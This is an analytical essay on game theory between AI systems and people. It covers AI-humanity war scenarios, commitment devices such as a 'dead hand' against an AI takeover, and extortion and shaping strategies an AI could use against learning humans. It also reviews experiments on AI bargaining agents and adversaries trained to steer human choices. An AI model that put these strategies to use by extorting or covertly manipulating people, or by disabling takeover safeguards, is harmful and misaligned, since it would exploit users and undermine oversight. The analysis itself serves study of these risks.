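The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ in how a side should respond to an attack: it does better by fighting back in a prisoner's dilemma and by holding back in chicken. In both games, attacking a side that holds back must leave the attacker better off than peace would. If it doesn't, for instance because the winner needs the loser's work, the game may be a stag hunt even without new rights. Salib and Goldstein at one point describe mutual conflict as the worst result for everyone, which would make the game chicken. But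 in their table, mutual conflict gives the lowest total, while the worst result for either side is to be attacked while holding back.

Their figure of 1,000 for mutual attack could come from a war over resources worth 5,000, in which each side has an even chance of winning and loses 1,500 in the fighting: 0.5 × 5,000 − 1,500 = 1,000. (The odds and the cost are invented.) If the fighting costs each side 3,000 instead, fighting back is worth −500, which is worse than the 0 from holding back, and the game becomes chicken. Changing the odds also changes the game:

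| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting back: AI, humanity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | −500, 2,500 | humanity attacks, the AI gives in |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,000, 1,000 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 80% | 1,500 | 2,500, −500 | the AI attacks, humanity gives in |
| 50% | 3,000 | −500, −500 | chicken |

The rows with a cost of 1,500 roughly match low, moderate and high power. At that cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the AI's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, the weaker side gives in and the stronger side takes everything without a war.

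The game also depends on what happens to a side that gives in. An AI that faces permanent deletion has little to lose by fighting back, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. If people promised to store it and run it again later, and it believed them, it would lose less by giving in. People might prefer living without power under an AI to a war fought with engineered diseases, but not if the AI would kill them anyway. So one side may do better by fighting back while the other does better by giving in.

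The right strategy depends on which game the two sides are playing. The next table shows what happens if one side visibly commits itself before the other chooses. Mutual attack is worth 1,000 to each side in the prisoner's dilemma and −500 in chicken. The committed side's payoff comes first.

| Commitment | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Attack whatever happens | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
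| Hold back whatever happens | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Hold back only if the other side does | 3,000, 3,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A commitment to attack wins everything in chicken but gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other side was going to attack anyway. A commitment to retaliate only if attacked works in both games, but the committed side has to detect an attack and respond in time. That kind of enforcement is difficult when attacking is easier than defending. Repeating the attack game doesn't help, because a permanently defeated side can't retaliate in the next round. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on a separate series of small trades, which a court can enforce and which give both sides something to lose.

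Confusing chicken with a prisoner's dilemma is dangerous. People who treated chicken as a prisoner's dilemma would attack at once and could start the war both sides most wanted to avoid. If they treated a prisoner's dilemma as chicken, they would rely on threats that couldn't deter the AI.

### Commitment and collision

In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen and can still turn. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained why having fewer options can strengthen a bargainer. The commitment has to be visible, hard to undo, and made before the other side commits itself.

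An AI might commit itself by rewriting its own code and letting people inspect the result. People might build a system that cuts power to data centres automatically. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency such as an attempted takeover. Losing that production could hurt an AI badly, while people could do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. If the device halved an AI's gain from a one-sided attack, from 5,000 to 2,500, the AI would gain less by attacking than the 3,000 it would get from peace. The device would have to work automatically, because people who had already lost might gain nothing by setting it off. It would also have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it.

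If both sides commit themselves to attacking, neither can give way and they go to war, just as incompatible demands in Baliga and Sjöström's example end in no sale. War is most likely when it is only slightly worse than giving in. Suppose neither side can see whether the other has committed itself, and consider the equilibrium where both randomise. If the payoff from war is −500, each side attacks 80% of the time, so war breaks out 64% of the time. If the payoff is −8,000, each attacks 20% of the time, and war breaks out 4% of the time.

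Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) that agents who choose actions for their consequences may race to commit first, and that committing too early can end in disaster. In a game of chicken, an agent that learns the other side has already committed does best to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done, which is also when it knows least about what the other would accept.

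Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help in a race to commit first. An AI that predicts people well may foresee that a stubborn government won't back down, and so give way itself. A government that doesn't understand the AI's threat won't yield to it. Speed helps only if the other side can verify a commitment quickly. If inspectors need a month to check an AI's new code, the government may commit itself during that month without knowing what the AI has done.

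### When the more capable side gives way

Self-driving cars may be at a disadvantage because they are careful. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who yields at a crossing. Pedestrians usually hesitate to step in front of a car because the driver may be distracted or aggressive. Self-driving cars will avoid risks, so Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity.

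Suppose a pedestrian values the time she saves by stepping out at 1 and the harm of being hit at 10,000. (The numbers are invented.) She gains by stepping out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 10,000. She therefore waits if human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, but steps out in front of self-driving cars if they fail once in 100,000 times. The cars' passengers then lose time they wouldn't have lost with a human driver. Compared with streets full of human drivers, this is a transfer from passengers to pedestrians, and better sensors and brakes make it more dependable.

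Millard-Ball thinks this could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but could also slow the adoption of self-driving cars because they would be slow in city traffic. His model is theoretical, but people have exploited the caution of real cars. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was a protest, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary pedestrians take advantage of such cars.

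A manufacturer could win back some bargaining power by making its cars more assertive. To restore the old balance completely, it would have to convince pedestrians that its cars might hit them, which regulators and customers are unlikely to accept. Cities could instead fine people who step into traffic, which would protect passengers' time without making the cars dangerous.

If an AI is known never to risk harming anyone, people can make it give way by putting themselves at risk, however capable it is. People can also be the cautious side. If an AI runs hospitals and power grids, a government that cares about the patients will hesitate to switch it off, and an AI that doesn't care about them can demand concessions. The government's threat to switch it off is more credible if the hospitals can keep working without the AI.

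## What each structure predicts when a capable agent shapes a learning human

A standoff over an off switch may happen only once, but people will deal with many AI agents repeatedly and adjust to how those agents treat them. An AI that can foresee these adjustments can choose its actions to steer them. The table shows the result each view predicts. Each pair gives the AI's payoff, then the human's.

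| View | Game | Without shaping | With shaping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | both gain |
| Trade | Final offer | 5, 2 | about 8, 2 | the AI captures the whole surplus |
| Contest over control | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with extortion | 1, 1 | 3.4, 1.8 | the AI captures three quarters of the surplus |
| Contest over control | Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | transfer of 1 |
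| Division of resources | Fixed sum | 5, 5 | 9, 1 | transfer of 4 |

In the stag hunt, the AI does the human a favour at its own expense. Suppose both have hunted hare for 100 rounds when the AI switches to stag, and she always picks the action that would have earned her more in total so far. Hare is 300 ahead at the switch and loses 1 of that lead each round, so she joins the AI after 300 rounds. The AI catches nothing in the meantime. It gives up 900 and needs another 900 rounds of shared stags to get that back. (If she believed it, the AI could simply tell her its plan.)

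In Chicken, the AI needs only a simple strategy. It stands firm in every round, and the human learns that yielding earns her 2 and standing firm earns her 0. In trade, the AI keeps offering her slightly more than her outside option of 2 until she learns that she won't get a better offer.

The 9, 1 result requires the human to keep making a mistake. Suppose she hides 10 in one of two boxes, and the AI keeps the 10 if it guesses the right box. If she picks at random, the AI averages 5. If she picks the left box 90% of the time, the AI can always guess left and average 9.

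### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a simple strategy can force an unequal division in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which most game theorists had assumed was impossible. An extortionate strategy guarantees that its user's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's. This multiple, called the extortion factor, is 3 here.

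The AI needs to remember only the last round. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. For each outcome, take the AI's gain over 1 and subtract three times the human's gain over 1:

| Last round | AI's gain over 1 | Human's gain over 1 | AI's gain minus 3 × human's | AI's chance of cooperating next |
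|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Only the AI cooperated | −1 | 3 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Only the human cooperated | 3 | −1 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is one twentieth of the fourth column, plus 1 if the AI has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

The AI's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long run these adjustments average out to zero. The fourth column must therefore average zero too. If the AI's average payoff is s_A and the human's is s_H, then

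(s_A − 1) − 3(s_H − 1) = 0, or s_A − 1 = 3(s_H − 1).

This holds whatever she does. (Press and Dyson prove it with determinants.) She can still decide how much there is to divide. If she cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, chosen at random, the AI cooperates in 0.6q of them, and the averages are

s_H = 1 + 0.8q and s_A = 1 + 2.4q.

Her best choice is to cooperate every time. The AI then cooperates in 60% of rounds and defects in the other 40%. She averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, and the AI averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Together they gain 3.2 over mutual defection, and the AI gets 2.4 of that. With the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Press and Dyson calculate averages of about 3.73 for the player in the AI's position and 1.91 for the other.

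A greedier AI gains little. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases its payoff only from 3.4 to about 3.58, while the human's falls from 1.8 to about 1.26. As the factor rises further, the AI's payoff never exceeds about 3.67, and the human's incentive to cooperate shrinks toward zero.

Press and Dyson prove that a player who remembers a thousand rounds does no better against this strategy than one who remembers a single round, and that a player can't escape it by changing her behaviour quickly.

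Another of their strategies comes even closer to pure shaping. If the AI cooperates with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 after the four outcomes in the table, her payoff averages exactly 2 whatever she does. By choosing other probabilities, it can set her average anywhere from 1 to 3. It could then slowly raise or lower her payoff to encourage any behavior, including some arbitrary pattern in her last thousand moves. It can't fix its own payoff in this way.

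Extortion works only on a learner who notices that cooperating raises her average over many rounds, even though defecting earns her 1 more in any single round. Press and Dyson describe an "evolutionary" player, who makes small changes to her whole strategy and keeps those that raise her score. They simulated such a player against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5, and in all ten runs shown she ended up giving it the highest payoff it could get. They don't have a proof that this always happens.

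A person who understands what the AI is doing can also refuse to cooperate until it offers better terms. Refusing lowers her payoff by 0.8 a round and the AI's by 2.4. If 100 rounds of refusal persuade the AI to accept a payoff of 3 each, she gains 1.2 a round from then on and recovers her losses after another 67 rounds. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But refusing doesn't help her if the AI has fixed its strategy and won't change it in response.

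Extortioners also do badly against each other. If two AIs each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, the only average payoffs that satisfy both are 1 each. An extortioner could avoid this by recognising other extortioners and treating them differently, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that opponents would soon evolve ways to defeat this recognition.

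### What an AI can get from a no-regret learner

Over time, a no-regret learner does about as well as if she had always played her best single action against the same AI moves. She is harder to extort than an evolutionary player because she takes the AI's moves as given. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned her 1 more in every round she cooperated, so she learns to defect, and both players end up with 1. She avoids extortion but misses the 0.8 she could have gained by giving in.

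*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a no-regret learner's opponent, here the AI, can get very close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy first and letting her respond. The AI plays that strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly her best one. Any other response loses her at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that each of her actions is sometimes better than her alternatives. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma never is, but there the AI can secure its Stackelberg value of 1 by defecting.

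Deng and colleagues also prove that the AI can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the payoffs always add up to the same total, the learner has only two actions, or she has no swap regret. Swap regret is a stricter test of whether, for each action she chose, another action would have been better over the rounds in which she chose it.

These limits change two of the predictions:

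| Game | Predicted result of shaping | Result against a no-regret human |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Final offer | about 8, 2 | about 8, 2 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 3.4, 1.8 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Fixed sum | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

Learning well protects the human from extortion and from falling into predictable habits. It doesn't help her in chicken or against a final offer, because she is already responding as well as she can. To do better in those games, she would need a commitment of her own or a better outside option.

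Even a no-regret learner can give the AI more than its Stackelberg value when the learner has three actions. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based, which means they nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues exploit this in the following game, where the AI chooses the row and 0.01 stands for a very small payoff.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
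|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The AI's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can average about 1 a round by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The human first learns to play Left. When the AI switches, Left quickly loses its tiny lead and Middle has not yet made up its losses from the first half, so she moves to Right, which gives the AI 2 a round.

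She averages about 0, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome, so by that baseline this is capture. But she could have earned 1 a round in the second half by playing Middle. A learner with no swap regret would have noticed that Middle was better than Right in the rounds where she played Right.

### Free at first

Braverman, Mao and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in auctions in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). In their example, a seller offers one item each round to a single buyer, who can always decline. Converted to dollars, the item is worth $1 to her in half the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, for an average of $2. No fixed price earns the seller more than $1 a round.

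The seller gives the item away for the first half of the rounds and charges $4 for it in the second half. The buyer keeps a separate running total of her gains from buying at each value, and buys as long as that total is at least zero. When the item is worth $2, she gains $2 a round and then loses $2 a round, so her total stays above zero until the end. When it is worth $1, she gains $1 a round and then loses $3 a round, so she stops buying two thirds of the way through. The table shows averages per round.

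| Seller's plan | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Fixed price of $2 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Fixed price of $4 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Free, then $4 | $1.33 | $0.50 |
| Best plan, with more bids to choose from | almost $2.00 | almost $0 |

Under the last plan, the seller takes nearly everything the item is worth to the buyer. The plan works against any mean-based buyer, even if the seller doesn't know how the buyer's value for the item is distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

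Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying $4 for something worth $2 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, because the buyer can't tell whether the high price is permanent or a brief exception.

If the buyer never bids more than the item is worth to her, the seller can no longer take everything, but it can still start with a minimum bid of $2 and lower it to $1 after a third of the rounds. When the item is worth $4, she keeps bidding $2 because that bid has a higher total payoff over the rounds so far than bidding $1. The seller averages about $1.17 per round and she keeps about $0.67.

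The second change protects her completely. When the item is worth $2, she can also compare her results with how she would have done by acting as she does when it is worth $1, and see that she should have stopped two thirds of the way through. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can earn essentially no more from a buyer who learns this way than from setting the best fixed price.

### When exploitation leaves the human better off

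An AI that hires people could use the same trick with pay. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a worker who learns by a mean-based rule and an employer who sees only whether her task succeeds. In the paper's example, rescaled so that a success is worth $60 to the employer, full effort costs the worker $30 and always succeeds, partial effort costs her $10 and succeeds half the time, and no effort costs nothing and always fails.

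The employer's best fixed bonus is either $20 or $40 per success. Both earn it $20 a task, but she gains nothing from the first and $10 a task from the second. Now suppose the employer pays slightly over $40 for the first half of the tasks and then nothing. When the bonus stops, she drops from full effort to some effort, because some effort still has a better record than doing nothing and keeps it until the final task. The employer averages $25 a task and she averages about $0. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that when tasks simply succeed or fail, some free-fall contract is the employer's best option against a mean-based worker.

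The worker doesn't always lose. Here is an invented case in which a success is worth $100:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $0 | 20% |
| Some | $28 | 60% |
| Full | $63 | 100% |

With a fixed bonus, the employer does best by paying nothing. It then earns $20 a task, and the worker gets $0. If it instead pays slightly over $87.50 per success for the first 80% of the tasks and nothing for the rest, she works fully at first and still makes some effort after the bonus stops. The employer then averages about $22 a task, and she averages about $14. Although the employer tricks her into unpaid work at the end, she gets seven eighths of the added surplus, because the bonus is worth offering only if that work follows.

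Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides gain in a set of contract problems with positive measure, so small changes to the numbers don't make the result disappear. There is no limit to how large the improvement can be. A worker with no swap regret would hold the employer to its best fixed contract, so the more naive learner does better in these cases, though there are also many problems in which the worker loses.

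### The baseline can change the verdict

In the $60 example, the free-fall contract earns the employer $5 a task more than either fixed bonus. Measured from the $20 bonus, the worker loses nothing and this is capture. Measured from the $40 bonus, she loses $10 a task, twice what the employer gains. Several rows of the prediction table are just as sensitive:

| Outcome | Baseline | AI's change | Human's change | Change in total |
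|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: 4, 2 | both yield: 3, 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Chicken: 4, 2 | both randomise: 2.67, 2.67 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Chicken: 4, 2 | crash: 0, 0 | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| Extortion: 3.4, 1.8 | both defect: 1, 1 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Extortion: 3.4, 1.8 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Final offer: 8, 2 | no deal: 5, 2 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Final offer: 8, 2 | equal split of the surplus: 6.5, 3.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

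When both drivers randomise in chicken, they crash in one round out of nine. If an AI commits to standing firm, the crashes stop and the total payoff rises, but the human ends up worse off.

The effect of extortion depends the most on how the players were already playing. Both the AI and the human gain if they were stuck in mutual defection. If they were already cooperating, extortion lowers their combined payoff, and the human loses three times what the AI gains.

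The right baseline depends on what would have happened if the AI hadn't tried to shape the human. Two ordinary no-regret learners in a prisoner's dilemma would both end up defecting, so payoffs of 1, 1 are a reasonable baseline for strangers with no way to build trust. For a company and a customer who have dealt honestly for years, 3, 3 is more accurate. In chicken, a baseline of 3, 3 makes sense only if some rule or custom keeps both sides yielding, since each could gain by standing firm while the other yields.

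### Where the assumptions fail for people

Most of these results assume that the AI knows the human's payoffs, that play lasts a long time, and that she can't leave for something better. How much a failed assumption matters depends on the game.

An AI that doesn't know the human's payoffs can try to find its best commitment by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions if she is a mean-based learner, but is far smaller if she has no swap regret. So a mean-based learner can be harder to figure out, even though she is easier to exploit. But an AI that has dealt with thousands of similar people, or has read her messages, may already know enough without experimenting. In chicken, for example, it needs to know only that she would rather yield than crash.

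The assumption that play lasts a long time is the least realistic one for a car buyer, but it is fairly realistic for someone who uses the same assistant every day. The AI may also need to know when play will end. In the $60 example, an employer whose worker leaves halfway through has earned only its usual $20 a task, and if the work continues past the planned end, the worker stops making any effort. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no changing contract can guarantee even a small advantage over the best fixed one. A person who might leave at any time is harder to exploit in this way, even if she never leaves.

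Being able to leave also limits extortion, if her alternative is good enough. If she can get 2 a round elsewhere, the AI has to lower its extortion factor from 3 to about 2.33 to keep her, which gives it 3.33 and her 2. An alternative worth 1.5 changes nothing, because she already gets 1.8.

Being free to leave isn't enough to protect a buyer who judges the seller by the wrong rounds. Braverman's buyer could decline in every round, but she kept buying because she still counted the early gifts in the seller's favour. If she counted only the latest tenth of the rounds, the same plan would earn the seller about $0.60 a round, less than any of the three fixed prices would earn.

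Unlike the learners in these theorems, people also think about why the other side is acting as it does. They may refuse an unfair division out of anger or to get a better one, and the threat of refusal gives an extortioner a reason to ask for less. Still, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion can be profitable against real people. Braverman and colleagues cite research in which most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. That supports using such models for routine commercial decisions, but it doesn't show that the advertisers were mean-based and so open to full extraction.

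People might protect themselves from manipulation by using software with better learning rules. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that an opponent can't manipulate a learner with no swap regret in finite games where both sides know the payoffs, but adds that this protection can take a very long time to take effect. It also requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several moves in sequence. Most dealings between a person and an AI have both, so software with no swap regret could still leave the person open to manipulation.

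An AI that shapes many people at once may find it harder to predict the result, because they also respond to each other. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the third player gets less than its Stackelberg value. That player can still guarantee itself a lower amount, given by a version of the Stackelberg value defined for several learners.

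### What "more capable" means in these games

In chess, the more capable player wins more often, but capability is much less clear in games where both sides can gain, as Ismail (2024) argues in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*. He calls a machine superhuman if it gets a higher payoff than a human opponent in at least one game, never gets a lower one in any game, and can earn at least the human average in every game. The players repeat each game with roles swapped so that neither benefits from a better starting position. The last condition rules out a machine that beats the human by leaving both players with low payoffs.

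Ismail proves that no machine can meet this definition if the human can see its strategy, responds rationally and remains unpredictable to it. If any of these assumptions fails, a superhuman machine becomes possible. The proof in an earlier version, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. In a ten-turn game, whoever stops at turn k gets k + 1, and the other player gets k − 1.

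Stopping is the better choice on the last turn, which makes it the better choice on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn, where the players get only 2 and 0. In experiments, people mostly continue when the total grows like this, and they earn more. A machine that stops at once therefore earns less than the average human. If the machine plans to stop at turn 8, a human who can see the plan stops at turn 7 and gets 8, while the machine gets 6.

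The machine hasn't played badly, though, since its 6 is twice the 3 it would have got by stopping at its first chance, on turn 2. It fails the test only because the human got more, which is a strange way to measure success in a game where both players can gain. The comparison also depends on the choice of scale, as does any measure of conflict between a person and an AI.

A theorem that no machine can be superior in every game doesn't protect people in any particular game. Ismail recommends giving select AI researchers and policymakers access to research on superhuman machines, so that people can see a machine's strategy. In the centipede game, seeing the strategy lets the human stop one turn earlier. But in chicken, an AI that is certain to stand firm gains when the human can see its strategy, because the human's best response is to yield.

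## What happened when capable agents dealt with people or weaker agents

Those predictions come mostly from theorems about idealised players. The theorems leave open whether a stronger agent makes the surplus larger or mainly takes a larger share of it, and how far an agent can shape people before they notice and resist. Experiments with real people and AI agents bear on both questions.

### A market run by agents

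Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put AI agents on both sides of a real market. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to spend and an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

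The company ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The real exchanges followed one of the all-Opus markets, but nobody knew which market was real until they had filled in a survey about the results.

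| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

If the two price effects add up, an item costs about $5.13 more when an Opus agent sells it to a Haiku agent than when a Haiku agent sells it to an Opus agent. That difference is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike had the same seller and buyer in two of the markets. It sold for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was.

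The higher price moved surplus from the buyer to the seller without making the bike more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bike was worth $20 to the seller and $90 to the buyer. The surplus is $70 in either case, and the seller gets $18 of it with Haiku and $45 with Opus. Both people still gain compared with no sale. Compared with a market in which both sides have equally good agents, the price effects are transfers from people with Haiku to people with Opus.

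The extra deals are harder to interpret. People made about 5.7 deals each per market, so two more is a large difference. Opus agents may have added to the surplus by finding trades that both sides wanted and a Haiku agent would have missed. But they may also have won deals that would otherwise have gone to people with Haiku agents, for instance when two buyers wanted the same lamp. The agents made 782 deals in all, an average of 195.5 per market, and the real all-Opus market had 186. This doesn't suggest that better agents increased trade across the whole market, though one market is too little evidence to be sure. The number of deals is also an imperfect measure of surplus, since one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

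Anthropic warns that it may have overestimated the price effects, because it did not assign buyers to sellers at random and Opus agents may have found better opportunities. It also says that the participants were employees who volunteered and that it did not make the market especially competitive.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the survey also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank those results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

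Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

This result fits the distributive view fairly well, because the better bargainer got better prices and the other side didn't object. But AI represented both sides, so the experiment measures a gap between two AI agents. It doesn't show what an AI would gain from a person who bargains for herself, or what it would do if it kept the money.

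### Trading chips

Measuring the surplus a market creates requires knowing what each item is worth to each person, not just its price. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assigned these values themselves. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. They take turns proposing trades, three times each, and keep any increase in the value of their chips.

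If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, trading it to the second player creates 70 cents of surplus. If the second player gives a green chip worth 50 cents to both of them in return, the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40. Players have to find such trades without knowing what the chips are worth to the other players.

The 216 human participants played in groups of three. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this one game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each value the other players' chips might have, and rules out values that don't fit what the others accept and reject. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

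| Players in the group | Surplus achieved, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People, and OpenAI's GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

In games with two, three and four colours of chips, the Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. The others often refused, yet these agents' groups gained the most. Refusals did little harm because everyone learned something about how the refuser valued the chips, and because these agents accept any trade that leaves them better off. People might have punished such offers. Their own proposals were close to one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair.

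The language models made far more generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one. Other language models accepted most of these offers, so their groups did about as well as groups of people or somewhat worse. Qian and colleagues expect that a harder bargainer could exploit this generosity, but they didn't test it, because every group contained only one type of player. Their study therefore shows how much surplus each type creates among its own kind, but not which type would gain at another's expense. The language models date from 2024, and later ones may concede less.

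Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, put people and AI into the same groups. Their results cover 243 people who played the chip game, again in threes. Everyone in a group was offered the same kind of help from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, the model suggested a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on the move she had planned. As a delegate, it moved for her, and she could not veto the move. On every turn she could also play without help, and the other two players didn't know whether she had.

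Groups without AI in the earlier study had achieved 53.7% of the maximum surplus. Access to a delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, access to a coach by 2.6 and access to an advisor by 0.6. The individual shares in the delegate games were:

| Player | Average surplus, as a share of the group's maximum |
|---|---|
| No AI in the game | 17.9% |
| Used the delegate for at least one proposal | 20.1% |
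| Never used it for a proposal | 21.8% |

On these figures, the delegates increased the surplus without taking it from players who didn't use them. Players who never delegated a proposal gained 3.9 points over the earlier groups, while those who delegated at least one gained 2.2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates improved the offers available to everyone. When people proposed trades without a delegate, the accepted ones created more joint value in delegate games than in the other two kinds of game.

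The evidence for this is weak, however. The paper's abstract calls the group gain significant, but it isn't after the paper's correction for three comparisons. The groups without AI were from a different study. People also chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may have been better at the game. The paper itself also points to the advisor games, where accepted AI proposals were about as numerous and as good, but the players who did without them gained nothing.

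When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of people chose the advisor and 19% chose the delegate. People changed 29% of the advisor's proposals, more often to a smaller trade than to a larger one. Waiting for the AI took about ten of the sixty seconds they had for a turn, which may have made them ignore it more often.

The delegate results give limited support to the view that AI and people gain by trading, while Project Deal supports the view that they compete over shares. Both views can be right because the two experiments involve different problems. In the chip game, the hard part is finding a trade that suits both sides, and a player gains nothing from an offer that the others reject. In a dispute over the price of one bike, the two sides have already found a trade and only have to agree on how to split the gains. The missing experiment is a chip game in which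 one player has a strong agent and the other two have none.

### Training an agent to steer people

None of these agents were trained to change how other players would behave later. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built agents for exactly that purpose. The work is old by the standards of AI, and its neural networks were tiny, but it remains a clear demonstration of shaping with human subjects. Their method has three steps:

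1. People play an ordinary version of a game, and a neural network learns to predict each person's next choice from her choices and rewards so far.
2. The network stays fixed while a second program, the adversary, plays against it many thousands of times and learns which rewards or signals push it toward a chosen goal.
3. New people play against the adversary. The network follows each person's choices, and the adversary uses the network's internal state to decide what to do next.

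The method avoids training the adversary directly on people, which would take far too long. It needs only records of their play, not a theory of how they learn.

In the simplest game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw whether each choice earned a reward of one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither square was better. Even so, the 157 people chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time. The adversary put rewards on that square when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so the person rarely saw them.

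In a second experiment, the adversary had much less information and control. People had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals and couldn't see how anyone responded. It put more of the rare signals late in the task, when people made more mistakes, and the average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

### One game, two objectives

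The third game comes closest to a dealing between a person and an AI. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the trustee returns as much of it as it likes. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. If she sends 10, they end the round with:

| Share the trustee returns | Investor | Trustee |
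|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

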